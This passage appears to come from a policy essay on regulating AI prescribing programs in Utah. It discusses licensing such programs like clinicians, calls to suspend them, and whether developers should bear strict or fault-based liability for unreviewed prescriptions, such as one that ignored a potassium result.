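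Licensing AI prescribing programs would let regulators suspend them. JAMA Internal Medicine (2025) announced an editorial in November that discusses licensing AI tools in a similar way to clinicians, which might let oversight adapt as the tools become more complex. According to the journal's summary, it is difficult to decide who is responsible and to find regulators with enough expertise. Suspending a program's licence would protect all of its patients at once, whereas suspending a doctor protects only that doctor's patients. Utah can already do much the same by cancelling an agreement, but neither measure would compensate the woman in the example.

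Public Citizen wants Utah to suspend its prescription programmes until it has reviewed their legality, safety and accountability. A narrower option is to hold the developer responsible first for any prescription that no clinician has read. The developer can add a potassium rule for every patient at once, while the named physician may not learn about a case until someone is hurt. The physician would remain responsible for cases she reviewed and for any protocol she wrote or approved. The patient would not have to pursue each party separately, because the developer could recover part of the cost from a cardiologist who ignored the result.

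Critics could object that strict liability would hold software to a higher standard than doctors. A doctor who misses a potassium result pays damages only if a court finds her negligent, while the developer might pay whenever its product proved defective. That could discourage developers from offering a service that made fewer mistakes than an ordinary clinic, or lead the service to refer so many cases to clinicians that patients gained little. A fault-based rule would avoid some of these problems, but patients would have to prove what reasonable prescribing software should do when no accepted standard exists yet. A legislature could instead set specific duties, such as requiring a recent potassium result for this drug, and make the developer liable for injuries caused by ignoring them.
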